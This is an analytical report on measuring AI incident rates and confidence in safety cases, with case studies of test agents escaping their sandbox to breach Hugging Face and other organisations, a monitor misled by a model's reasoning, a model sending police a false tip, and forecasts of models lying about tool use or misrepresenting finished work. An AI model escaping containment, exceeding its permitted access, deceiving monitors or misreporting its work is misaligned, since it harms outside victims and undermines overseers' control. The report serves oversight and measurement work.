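In one example, driving software found 2,334 traffic cones in tests and missed 106. These results give a belief of 95.6%, a disbelief of 4.3% and an uncertainty of 0.1%, before further uncertainty is added for possible weaknesses in the test data. A monitor then checks ten video frames at a time during a simulated drive. A frame fails if the software misses at least half of the nearby cones. Frames that pass raise belief gradually, while any failure immediately moves some belief to disbelief.

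Under simple counting, one failure would barely change the belief. Adding nine good frames and one bad one to the original counts only lowers it from 95.58% to 95.55%. Herd and Heinemann wanted belief to change faster, so they departed from Bayes' rule.

Bayes' rule can also lower confidence sharply if the calculation includes the possibility that the argument is wrong. In the worked example, one incident cut confidence from 90% to 0.9%. The subjective-logic penalty depends on the share of failed frames and a chosen formula, not on a likelihood ratio, so it is better suited to prompting an investigation than to estimating risk. The subjective-logic method also needs suitable thresholds and accurate monitoring. The simulation supplied the true position of every cone, but an AI developer has no such list of its models' misbehaviour.

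### The Space Shuttle

Before the Challenger accident in January 1986, NASA officials regularly put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 flights, according to The New York Times (2005). Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If the official figure had been right, the chance of losing at least one shuttle by then would have been about 1 in 4,000.

Other analysts had given much higher estimates. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists an estimate of 1 in 35. The 24 successful flights had only doubled the odds in favour of the official figure over the 1 in 35 estimate, and the accident then cut those odds by a factor of about 2,900. Someone who began 99% confident in the official figure and 1% confident in the 1 in 35 estimate should have ended about 6.5% confident in the official figure.

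One Shuttle loss in 25 flights left a 95% interval of 0.1% to 20% for the risk of loss per flight. That was enough to reject an estimate of 1 in 100,000, but not to choose between 1 in 500 and 1 in 10. By July 2005, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, and the interval had narrowed to roughly 0.2% to 6%. NASA's own estimate by then was about 1 in 100.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) later used NASA's newest risk model to estimate the danger of earlier flights. The estimated risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight and fell little over the first 25. At a constant risk of 1 in 12, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row would still be about 1 in 8, so the early successes were weak evidence of safety.

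The people who made the hindcast already knew what had destroyed both Shuttles. Benjamin and colleagues tried to remove that advantage by taking out what NASA learned from the two accidents. They estimated that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. For early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, the total risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Delta, which used parts from an earlier rocket and replaced the ones that had failed, total and known risk were roughly equal. This suggests that a new kind of AI system needs a larger allowance for unknown risks than a modest revision of a familiar one does.

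### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers estimate accident rates by listing the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core and combining the probability of each step. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) compared such estimates with the historical record. He counted eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years (the combined operating years of all commercial reactors) through 2012, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years. The makers of three newer designs claimed rates between one every 10 million reactor-years and one every 1.4 million or so.

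At the highest of those claimed rates, the expected number of accidents over the whole record would have been about 0.01. Starting from a uniform prior, Raju found a probability of about 5 in 10²⁴ that the true rate was as low as that claim. He warned against taking the exact number literally and said there were too few data to establish the true rate.

The estimates had relied heavily on the assumption that backup systems fail independently. Fukushima had 13 backup generators, and the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would have been about 1 in 100 billion.

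The definition of an accident also affects the comparison. A major American study in 1975 predicted one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years, or about 0.76 over the record that Raju used. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the predicted rate were correct, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%, which counts against the prediction but doesn't rule it out. Raju counts eight, because he includes smaller meltdowns and counts each of the three damaged Fukushima reactors separately. The chance of eight or more would have been about 1 in 700,000. Counting Fukushima once reduces his total to six, and the chance of six or more would have been about 1 in 7,000. This last figure is probably the fairest if the definition includes partial meltdowns, because one tsunami damaged all three Fukushima reactors.

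The main objection is that reactor designs have changed, so newer reactors might be much safer than the ones that had accidents. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) distinguishes a historical accident rate from a prediction about future operation.

Raju modeled reactor safety as improving exponentially as the industry gained experience, and the probability that the manufacturers' claimed accident rates were right stayed below about 1 in 10 billion. But he assumed that safety had improved by a factor of 50 at most, while getting from the observed rate to the claimed ones would take a factor of roughly 740 to 5,200. His assumption therefore nearly ruled out the manufacturers' position from the start. The accident record is strong evidence against such low rates for the reactors that produced it. For a new design, it is better evidence about the method used to estimate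 the risk, which had already understated the risk of older reactors.

AI developers can make the same defence by saying that an incident involved an old model. The defence is reasonable if they can show which change removed the cause. It is much weaker if they used the same kind of argument to vouch for the old model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. AI agents escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model never meant for release did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. Platformer's *A big week for AI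 denialism* calls this the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system devising and carrying out such an attack.

Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. These were steps in a connected series of attacks, so they are not 17,000 independent pieces of evidence.

The incident bears on four claims, and its likelihood ratio is different for each. The table gives illustrative probabilities for a reader who was 90% confident in each claim beforehand. The "evidence" in each row is the part of the incident relevant to that claim.

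| Claim | Chance of the evidence if the claim is right | Chance if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio against the claim | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test environment keeps models off the internet | 0.1% | 50% | 500 | 1.8% |
| Staff would notice a breach within a day | 2% | 50% | 25 | 26% |
| The models have no hostile aims of their own | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 86% |
| The models pose a low risk of catastrophe | 20% | 60% | 3 | 75% |

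Containment has the largest ratio because the models did what the environment was supposed to prevent. This evidence applies mainly to OpenAI's research systems. The company's released products run with additional safeguards, which OpenAI says would have identified the activity as unsafe. This claim is relevant to the risk from its products, but it comes from the company's own analysis after the event.

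The dates are damaging to claims about detection. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

There were also earlier warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents gain internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the tests, but they advised that the test could continue. So the monitoring tools worked at least some of the time, and part of the failure was in how people responded. These events also make the period before July a poor example of a clean record.

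A breach that nobody notices is much more dangerous than either failure alone. If the two claims are independent, the reader's probability that both are wrong rises from 1% to about 72%.

The evidence about motives is harder to interpret. OpenAI says the attack happened because the models were trying to solve the test, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions, and went looking for them. A model with hostile aims might break out, but so might a very persistent one that cared only about its score, so the likelihood ratio for hostile aims is close to 1. The evidence would be far stronger against the claim that models stay within the limits their operators intend, since agents in separate runs had crossed those limits from May onwards.

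One question reported in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) is whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking, or whether its goals had drifted as it passed work to other agents. Records of the models' reasoning could help answer that. If they showed agents hiding their actions from staff for reasons unrelated to the test, the ratio for hostile aims would rise well above 1.

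The incident should also raise estimates of catastrophic risk, but by less than it lowers confidence in containment. The models breached a real company's defences, and Platformer reports that AI safety experts took this as a sign of "critical" cyber capability. But the agents were trying to get test answers, and a catastrophe would require much greater harm. A sceptic could reasonably choose a ratio of 10 instead of 3, which would leave 47% confidence in the low-risk claim instead of 75%. A ratio of 500 would be hard to justify, because it would mean the incident was almost impossible unless catastrophic risk was high.

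### After a repair

A repair lowers the risk by the share of it that came from the fault, multiplied by the chance that the repair works. In the worked example, an incident raised next year's risk to 9.9%. If the fault accounted for half of that risk and the repair has an 80% chance of removing it, the risk falls by 40%, to about 6%. Getting back to the 1% risk from before the incident would require removing about 90% of the 9.9%.

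Barrett and colleagues leave open whether dealing with a doubt should restore the original confidence in a safety case or increase it. After an incident, there is good reason to keep confidence below its original level for a while, even if the developer fixes the specific fault, because the incident also suggests that the developer's methods miss faults.

Repairs to the Shuttle made a large difference in total, but no single repair justified returning to the original claim about its safety. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut the estimated risk by about 40%, which would take a risk of 1 in 12 to 1 in 20. When NASA later changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a rule against using Freon, the risk unexpectedly rose by about 80%. Changes after the loss of Columbia cut it by about 35%. Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps when accidents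 exposed its main causes, and fell almost tenfold over the whole programme.

On 5 July, OpenAI staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. Over the next day, the staff took the affected system offline and blocked the known weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July. From 8 July, agents exploited a different weakness in the same service to reach the internet. The first repairs could have fixed the known weaknesses completely and still done little to reduce the overall risk, because the service contained other faults and the agents were good at finding them.

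A repair deserves more credit when it removes a whole route to harm. After discovering the July breach, OpenAI removed the service from that research environment and initially blocked all outbound network access. This protects against unknown faults in the service as well as known ones. If staff later restore some access so the models can do useful work, part of the risk returns.

Repeating the original attack is necessary, but it only tests whether the known route is closed. A stronger test is to give capable models or security specialists time to look for new routes. Even then, if a developer says the repairs have cut breaches from 1 in 50 rounds of testing to 1 in 500, it would take about 165 rounds without a breach to favour the new figure over the old one by 20 to 1.

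Repairing the environment may also leave a problem in the model. Some of the agents involved in July came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while agents could still communicate through the service and use it to reach the internet. OpenAI later stopped all training and use of that model and locked away the affected versions. This greatly reduces the risk from that model, but a new model trained similarly could develop the same habits. To justify a lower risk estimate for the next model, OpenAI would need evidence that it had changed its training as well as its network.

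## Counting incidents and opportunities for them

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. The calculations so far took both numbers as known, but in practice a developer has to decide what counts as one incident, search for incidents that nobody noticed at the time, and work out which runs gave a model the opportunity to cause one. These choices can change the rate by a factor of thousands.

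### Anthropic's searches of its transcripts

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching the transcripts (full records) of its own cyber test runs for similar failures. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set of tests with internet access that its earlier search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1 in 52, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse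 severity.

The table gives the resulting rates, with exact 95% intervals that treat the incidents as independent.

| Incidents | Denominator | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 141,006 cyber-test runs | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,100 |
| 4 | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 8.4 million to 1 in 900,000 |
| 4 | 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 441 million to 1 in 47 million |

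The highest rate is more than 2,500 times the lowest, and their intervals are far apart. These intervals account only for chance variation in the number of incidents, so they can look precise even when the denominator is wrong for the purpose.

### Which runs were opportunities

The right denominator depends on the claim. The 141,006 runs suit a claim about cyber tests with safeguards off. If Anthropic planned another 200,000 such tests under the same conditions, the top rate implies about four more incidents, while the bottom rate implies 0.002. The 481 million transcripts suit a claim about all of the company's internal work, provided the mix of work stays the same. Neither suits a claim about released products, which run with safeguards that the test models lacked.

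Not all of the 141,006 runs were real opportunities for an incident. A model could break into an outside system only if its test environment had an open route to the internet, and Anthropic had intended to have no such routes. The incident rate is therefore the share of runs with an open route multiplied by the chance of an incident in those runs.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of the number of opportunities. AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with an interval of 10% to 36%), affecting real people and organisations. If the same rate had applied in Anthropic's own tests, the six runs with break-ins from the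 first search would imply only about 29 runs with a usable route to the internet. The real figure could be quite different, because the models and tests differed and AISI's count covers a broader class of actions. But it's plausible that the rate in Anthropic's tests was low mostly because the networks were closed, and much less because the models were cautious.

The fourth incident can't just be added to the other three, because the overlooked set of tests adds runs as well as an incident. Including that set raises the rate if it held fewer than about 47,000 runs and lowers the rate if it held more. Outsiders also lack a breakdown of the original 141,006 runs. The US congressman Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not fully answered his question about which period, models and types of test those runs covered. Without those details, outsiders can't calculate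 a rate for one model or compare one quarter with the next.

Runs also differ in length. Those with incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. In the Claude Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking its intended target before it found a real company with a similar name. If the testers had stopped it after 1,000 actions, the run would have counted as incident-free. Many of the 481 million transcripts are probably far shorter than that, so hours or actions may be a fairer measure of exposure than runs.

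### What counts as one incident

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, because four runs of one test attacked the same company. Other organisations divide the same events differently. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) puts the break-ins at three organisations into one entry. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, gives the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 cases separate entries but combines what Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents did in AISI's tests into one. Any of these rules could work, but adding up entries from different collections gives a total that means very little.

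The count also depends on how severe an event must be to qualify. A month after Anthropic published the results of the wide search, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases that the company considered significantly less severe than the break-ins. For example, models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. These cases are consistent with Anthropic's earlier statement that it had found nothing else as serious, but that statement did not mean there had been no other incidents.

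An incident's classification can change later. In July, Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. By September, after further analysis, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. A count of misalignment incidents would have risen from zero to three without any new incidents.

### Incidents that nobody notices

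Let *d* be the fraction of incidents that someone notices. If each trial has a probability *p* of causing an incident, it has a probability of only *p* × *d* of causing a known one. By the rule of three, *n* trials without a known incident put an upper bound of about 3/*n* on that product, so the bound on the true rate is:

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *d*)

Suppose a company runs 1 million tasks and knows of no incidents. The 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 3 in a million if the company would notice every incident, but 30 in a million if it would notice only one in ten. If it would notice none, the record sets no bound.

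Unless outsiders report incidents, *d* can't exceed the share of runs that the developer checks. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. Victims may not notice the incidents that the developer misses. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion.

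Checking every run helps, but the checks can miss incidents. If each stage of a two-stage search catches 90% of the incidents that reach it, the whole search catches 81%. Anthropic's wide search found all four incidents the company already knew about, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find four out of four about 5% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what those four cases looked like, which made the test easier.

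A better way to estimate *d* is to plant a varied set of invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. If it finds 190 of 200, the 95% interval for *d* is 91% to 98%, at least for incidents like the planted ones.

An average value of *d* can hide large differences between incidents. For example, the monitor misled by Mythos 5's written reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning, and about 50% once staff removed it. If misleading reasoning tends to accompany the most serious misbehaviour, monitors that read it will miss a larger share of the most serious incidents than of other incidents.

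Detection also takes time. On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic took more than two months to find out (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*), and it informed the police on 7 October, CBS News reported. An officer reading a tip from a public website has no obvious way to tell that a model wrote it, so the police were unlikely to report it as an AI incident. The January break-in took about seven months to surface.

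With delays like these, the most recent months nearly always look the safest. Suppose a developer has run 100,000 tests in the past two months and knows of no incidents, but only 10% of incidents become known that quickly. The bound on the incident rate is then about 1 in 3,300, rather than the 1 in 33,000 it would be if all incidents became known that quickly. The developer can lower the bound later if, after a year, it still knows of no incidents from those two months.

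### The gap in Anthropic's biology filters

Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms that contractors use to give feedback on the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges in those eleven months. The lack of alarms from this traffic was not evidence of safety, because the filters that could have raised them were off.

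Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to review every message people had sent in the raw transcripts. The review flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

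This restored some of the evidence the company had lost. Finding no misuse in 133 million exchanges puts the upper bound on its rate at about 1 in 44 million if the review would have caught every case, or 1 in 22 million if it would have caught half.

The weakest part is the red-teaming sample. Finding nothing concerning in a sample of 30 from 378 transcripts is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 34 concerning ones in the whole group. Anthropic thought that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Misuse would have been easiest to hide in these transcripts because requesting dangerous material was part of the job. Reading the other 348 would have been a fairly easy way to strengthen the conclusion.

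### Runs that share a fault

One outside company, Irregular, built all four tests in which Anthropic found break-ins, and each time a misconfiguration left the internet open. The January model got out by the same route as the research model in one of the later incidents. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model also mistook the same real company for its fictional target. In that company's system, it found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created, so earlier runs may have changed what the model encountered in later ones.

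Events with a shared cause carry less information than the same number of independent events. Suppose a single fault produced all three incidents in the first search. Then the independent count is one fault, with a 95% interval of 0.025 to 5.6. At three incidents per fault, the interval for the incident rate becomes 1 in 1.9 million to 1 in 8,400 runs. The central estimate is still 1 in 47,000, but the upper end of the interval is now 220 times the lower end, compared with 14 times if the incidents were independent.

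Statisticians describe this loss of information with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would be as informative as the clustered ones. For clusters of equal size, the standard formula is:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number in each cluster, and *ρ* is the correlation between two runs in the same cluster. If *ρ* is 0, the runs are independent. If it is 1, all the runs in a cluster turn out the same way.

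Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean runs, made up of 500 runs in each of 20 test environments. The table shows how the upper bound on the failure rate depends on *ρ*. (Using the effective sample size in this way is an approximation.)

| Correlation within an environment | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 1,669 | 0.18% |
| 0.1 | 196 | 1.5% |
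| 1 | 20 | 14% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the bound six times as high. The developer can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because it contains no failures to compare, and has to use earlier incidents or knowledge of how the environments work instead.

The number of relevant trials also depends on what the developer wants to predict. If it is another run in one of the same 20 environments, the 10,000 runs are close to 10,000 relevant trials, since any serious fault in those environments would probably have appeared by now. If it is a run in a new environment, the developer has only 20 relevant trials, because the main danger is a fault that the old environments lacked. Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents many times in its own experiments, and similarly noted that more samples from the same actions would add little precision because repeated draws are highly correlated.

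For the contractor exchanges, the natural unit is a person if the worry is that a contractor might be trying to build a weapon. Finding no cases among 50,000 people gives an upper bound of about 1 in 17,000, assuming the review would have caught every case. This bound is much weaker than 1 in 44 million exchanges because each contractor accounted for about 2,700 exchanges on average.

When incidents share a fault, one repair can prevent several of them. Anthropic believes that none of the four break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But the record is weak evidence of how often other partners make similar mistakes. If Anthropic had used five partners (an invented number) and one had left internet access open, the 95% interval for the share of partners with such a fault would be 0.5% to 72%.

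### Disclosures that prompt searches

Anthropic looked for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

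Incident counts look very different depending on whether the analyst uses the date of disclosure or the date of occurrence. Anthropic disclosed no break-ins in the first half of 2026, three in July and one in September. One of the four occurred in January and the other three between April and July. Counting by disclosure date suggests a sudden outbreak in the summer, which disappears when counting by occurrence date, although four events are too few to establish a trend either way.

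Suppose, for example, that three companies each have two incidents a year and notice 5% of them. Over two years, they should expect to report 0.6 incidents in total. Then one company discloses an incident, and all three search their records for those two years with a method that catches 80% of incidents. They should now expect to find 9.6 incidents, sixteen times as many, even though the models are exactly as safe as before.

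The new cases should still raise a reader's estimate of the past incident rate, since the earlier count of zero came from companies that had hardly looked. They are much weaker evidence that the rate is rising. A surge of reports was likely after such a disclosure whether the rate was rising or flat, so the likelihood ratio between the two is close to 1. To measure a trend, a developer would have to apply the same search to old and new transcripts and compare rates by when the incidents occurred.

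Reporting can also make counts too low. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents, gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. A fall in the number of reports under such a law might mean only that companies have become more reluctant to file them.

### What a reporting scheme would have to record

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that, as of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI. They compare schemes on seven dimensions, such as who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether near misses count, but none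 of the seven is exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for an incident.

That omission makes sense if the aim is to learn from individual cases, because engineers can trace the cause of a failure without knowing how many other runs went well. But to calculate a rate, they need the total number of runs. Raju could estimate how often reactors suffer core damage because the operating years of the world's reactors are on record, including the uneventful ones, but there is no equivalent public record of AI use.

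Wei and Heim also found that reporting schemes rarely combine learning with holding companies to account, since people are less willing to volunteer information that could lead to a fine. They regard the voluntary aviation scheme that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator as the gold standard of its type, partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. Such a scheme can collect many near misses, but the number of reports depends on people's willingness to send them, so it is a poor basis for estimating an incident rate. Regulators would probably need compulsory reports with a fixed definition of an incident to estimate one. The table lists what those reports would have to include.

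| Information | Why a rate needs it |
|---|---|
| Date of the incident and date of discovery | Separates a rise in incidents from a rise in searching, and shows how long detection takes |
| Severity, on a scale set in advance | Keeps the threshold for counting an incident the same from year to year |
| Number of runs involved and any fault they shared | Prevents one fault from counting as several independent events |
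| Total runs and hours, by model, type of task, safeguards and internet access | Supplies the denominator for each claim, including for periods without incidents |
| Share of runs checked, and share of planted incidents caught | Gives an estimate of *d* |

Rounded figures would usually be good enough for developers who may consider the volume of their testing a trade secret. Rounding the number of runs to one significant figure changes the rate by less than half, whereas the interval around a rate based on three incidents spans a factor of 14. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem because their developers see neither the incidents nor the number of runs. Matias and Zhang propose collecting reports from the whole chain of companies that deploy a model, and those companies could also supply the number of runs.

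A scheme that left out the detection figures would reward companies for not looking for incidents. Suppose two developers each complete 200,000 comparable runs in a quarter. The first checks 80% of them with a monitor that catches 90% of planted incidents, so *d* is 72%. It reports two incidents with unrelated causes, which gives an estimated rate of 1 in 72,000 and an upper limit of about 1 in 20,000. The second developer uses the same monitor but checks only 1% of its runs, and reports no incidents. Its *d* is 0.9%, so its record is consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 600.

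## Forecast misbehaviour rates checked after release

A developer decides whether to release a new model before most of its users have tried it, so any forecast of its misbehaviour rate has to rely on data from another model. The developer may have millions of conversations with the previous model, but the new one could respond differently in any of them.

### Exchangeability and hindcasts

Using past outcomes to forecast later ones relies on exchangeability. A person treats a series of outcomes as exchangeable if they would give every reordering of it the same probability. For example, someone who expects one failure in the next 1,000 conversations must think it as likely to come in the 3rd conversation as in the 900th. Exchangeable outcomes need not be independent, because several early failures can raise the person's expectation of later ones by providing evidence about a failure rate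 that all the conversations share.

After retraining, the old model's answers and the new model's are no longer exchangeable. But people will probably ask the new model much the same things as they asked the old one, so a developer can reuse the old requests and collect the new model's answers to them.

Weather services do something similar when they upgrade a forecasting model. They run the new version on past dates, using only the observations available at the time, and compare these hindcasts with the weather that followed. If the hindcasts for winter nights are 1°C too warm on average, forecasters can subtract 1°C from the new model's forecasts for those nights from its first day in use. The correction works as long as future winters resemble past ones.

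A weather service can score its hindcasts immediately because past weather was the same whichever model was forecasting it. An AI developer can't do this with past conversations, because they show only how the old model behaved. Running the new model on them produces a forecast, which the developer can score only after release.

### The deployment-simulation study

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach on OpenAI's GPT-5 series of models. Their method has five steps:

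1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model, with identifying information removed. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have an AI grader with fixed instructions label every reply. The share it flags in each category is the forecast.
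5. After release, have the same grader label a sample of the new model's real replies, and compare the two rates.

The same grader labels both samples, so the study tests forecasts of how often replies are flagged. If the grader missed half of the misbehaviour in both samples, a forecast could match the measured rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high.

The team tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, help with violent crime and replies that reinforce delusions. The other nine include lying about tools, claiming that unfinished work is done, and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search.

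The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The measured rates describe a large part of ChatGPT use, but not all.

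### Frozen forecasts and how the team scored them

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, and only those for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered forecasts, hypotheses and a scoring rule for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the rival forecasts, and both corrections made its own method look worse by comparison.

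The team compared its forecasts with two alternatives. The first was the rate observed for the previous model, GPT-5.2. The second used failure rates on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. To turn these rates into forecasts, the team fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. With only three points per line, this second method was probably weaker than it could have been.

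For a forecast rate *p*, and *K* flagged replies out of *N*, the score was:

score = −[*K* × log(*p*) + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

This is the negative log-likelihood per reply, or average logarithmic score. Lower values are better. The researchers avoided infinite penalties by adding half a case to each count, so that no forecast was exactly zero.

They then averaged the difference in score between two methods over all the categories. If neither method were better, each category's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The nine categories with Challenging Prompts forecasts have 512 combinations of signs, and in 24 of them the simulation's average advantage is at least as large as the one observed. The p-value is therefore 24/512, or 0.047. The table gives the p-values at each stage.

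| Stage | Simulation against GPT-5.2's rates | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts registered on 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team's pre-release forecasts did not clearly beat either rival. The final p-value against Challenging Prompts is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues do not call the result confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

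### How good the forecasts were

The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
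| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | GPT-5.2's rate |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | GPT-5.2's rate |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | GPT-5.2's rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | GPT-5.2's rate |

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were fairly reliable, with 15 of the 20 within a factor of two of the observed rate. Twelve of the 20 were too low and seven were too high. The worst, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. Across the 11 categories of disallowed content, the forecasts add up to 222 flags per 100,000 replies, compared with 312 observed. A developer relying on them would have expected about 30% fewer flags than it got, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

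Across 60 pairs of category and model, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of resolution than it may seem, because much of the correlation comes from easy distinctions. For example, fabricated facts were far more common than extremist content in both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that repeat GPT-5.2's rates.

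Predicting how rates change between models is a harder test. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, pooled over three releases, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed. Three of those cases were in the extremism category, where no model had failed on the Challenging Prompts, so those prompts gave no basis for predicting a direction. With the misalignment categories included, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

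Selecting the rates that turned out to change is a mild form of the forecaster's dilemma, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. Grouping the rates by forecast avoids this problem. In the same disallowed-content data, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them. The forecasts of direction still look good, though the sample is small.

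The study's main hypothesis about forecasting skill failed because, overall, the simulation did not beat the forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Measured by the ratio between forecast and observed rates, it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

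The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The poor forecast for fabricated facts counted about 70 times as much as the improvement on extremism, and without that category the average would have favoured the simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes its grader for fabricated facts as relatively imprecise. That doesn't justify dropping the category after the results are known, but if one category can reverse the result, 20 categories are too few to settle which method is better.

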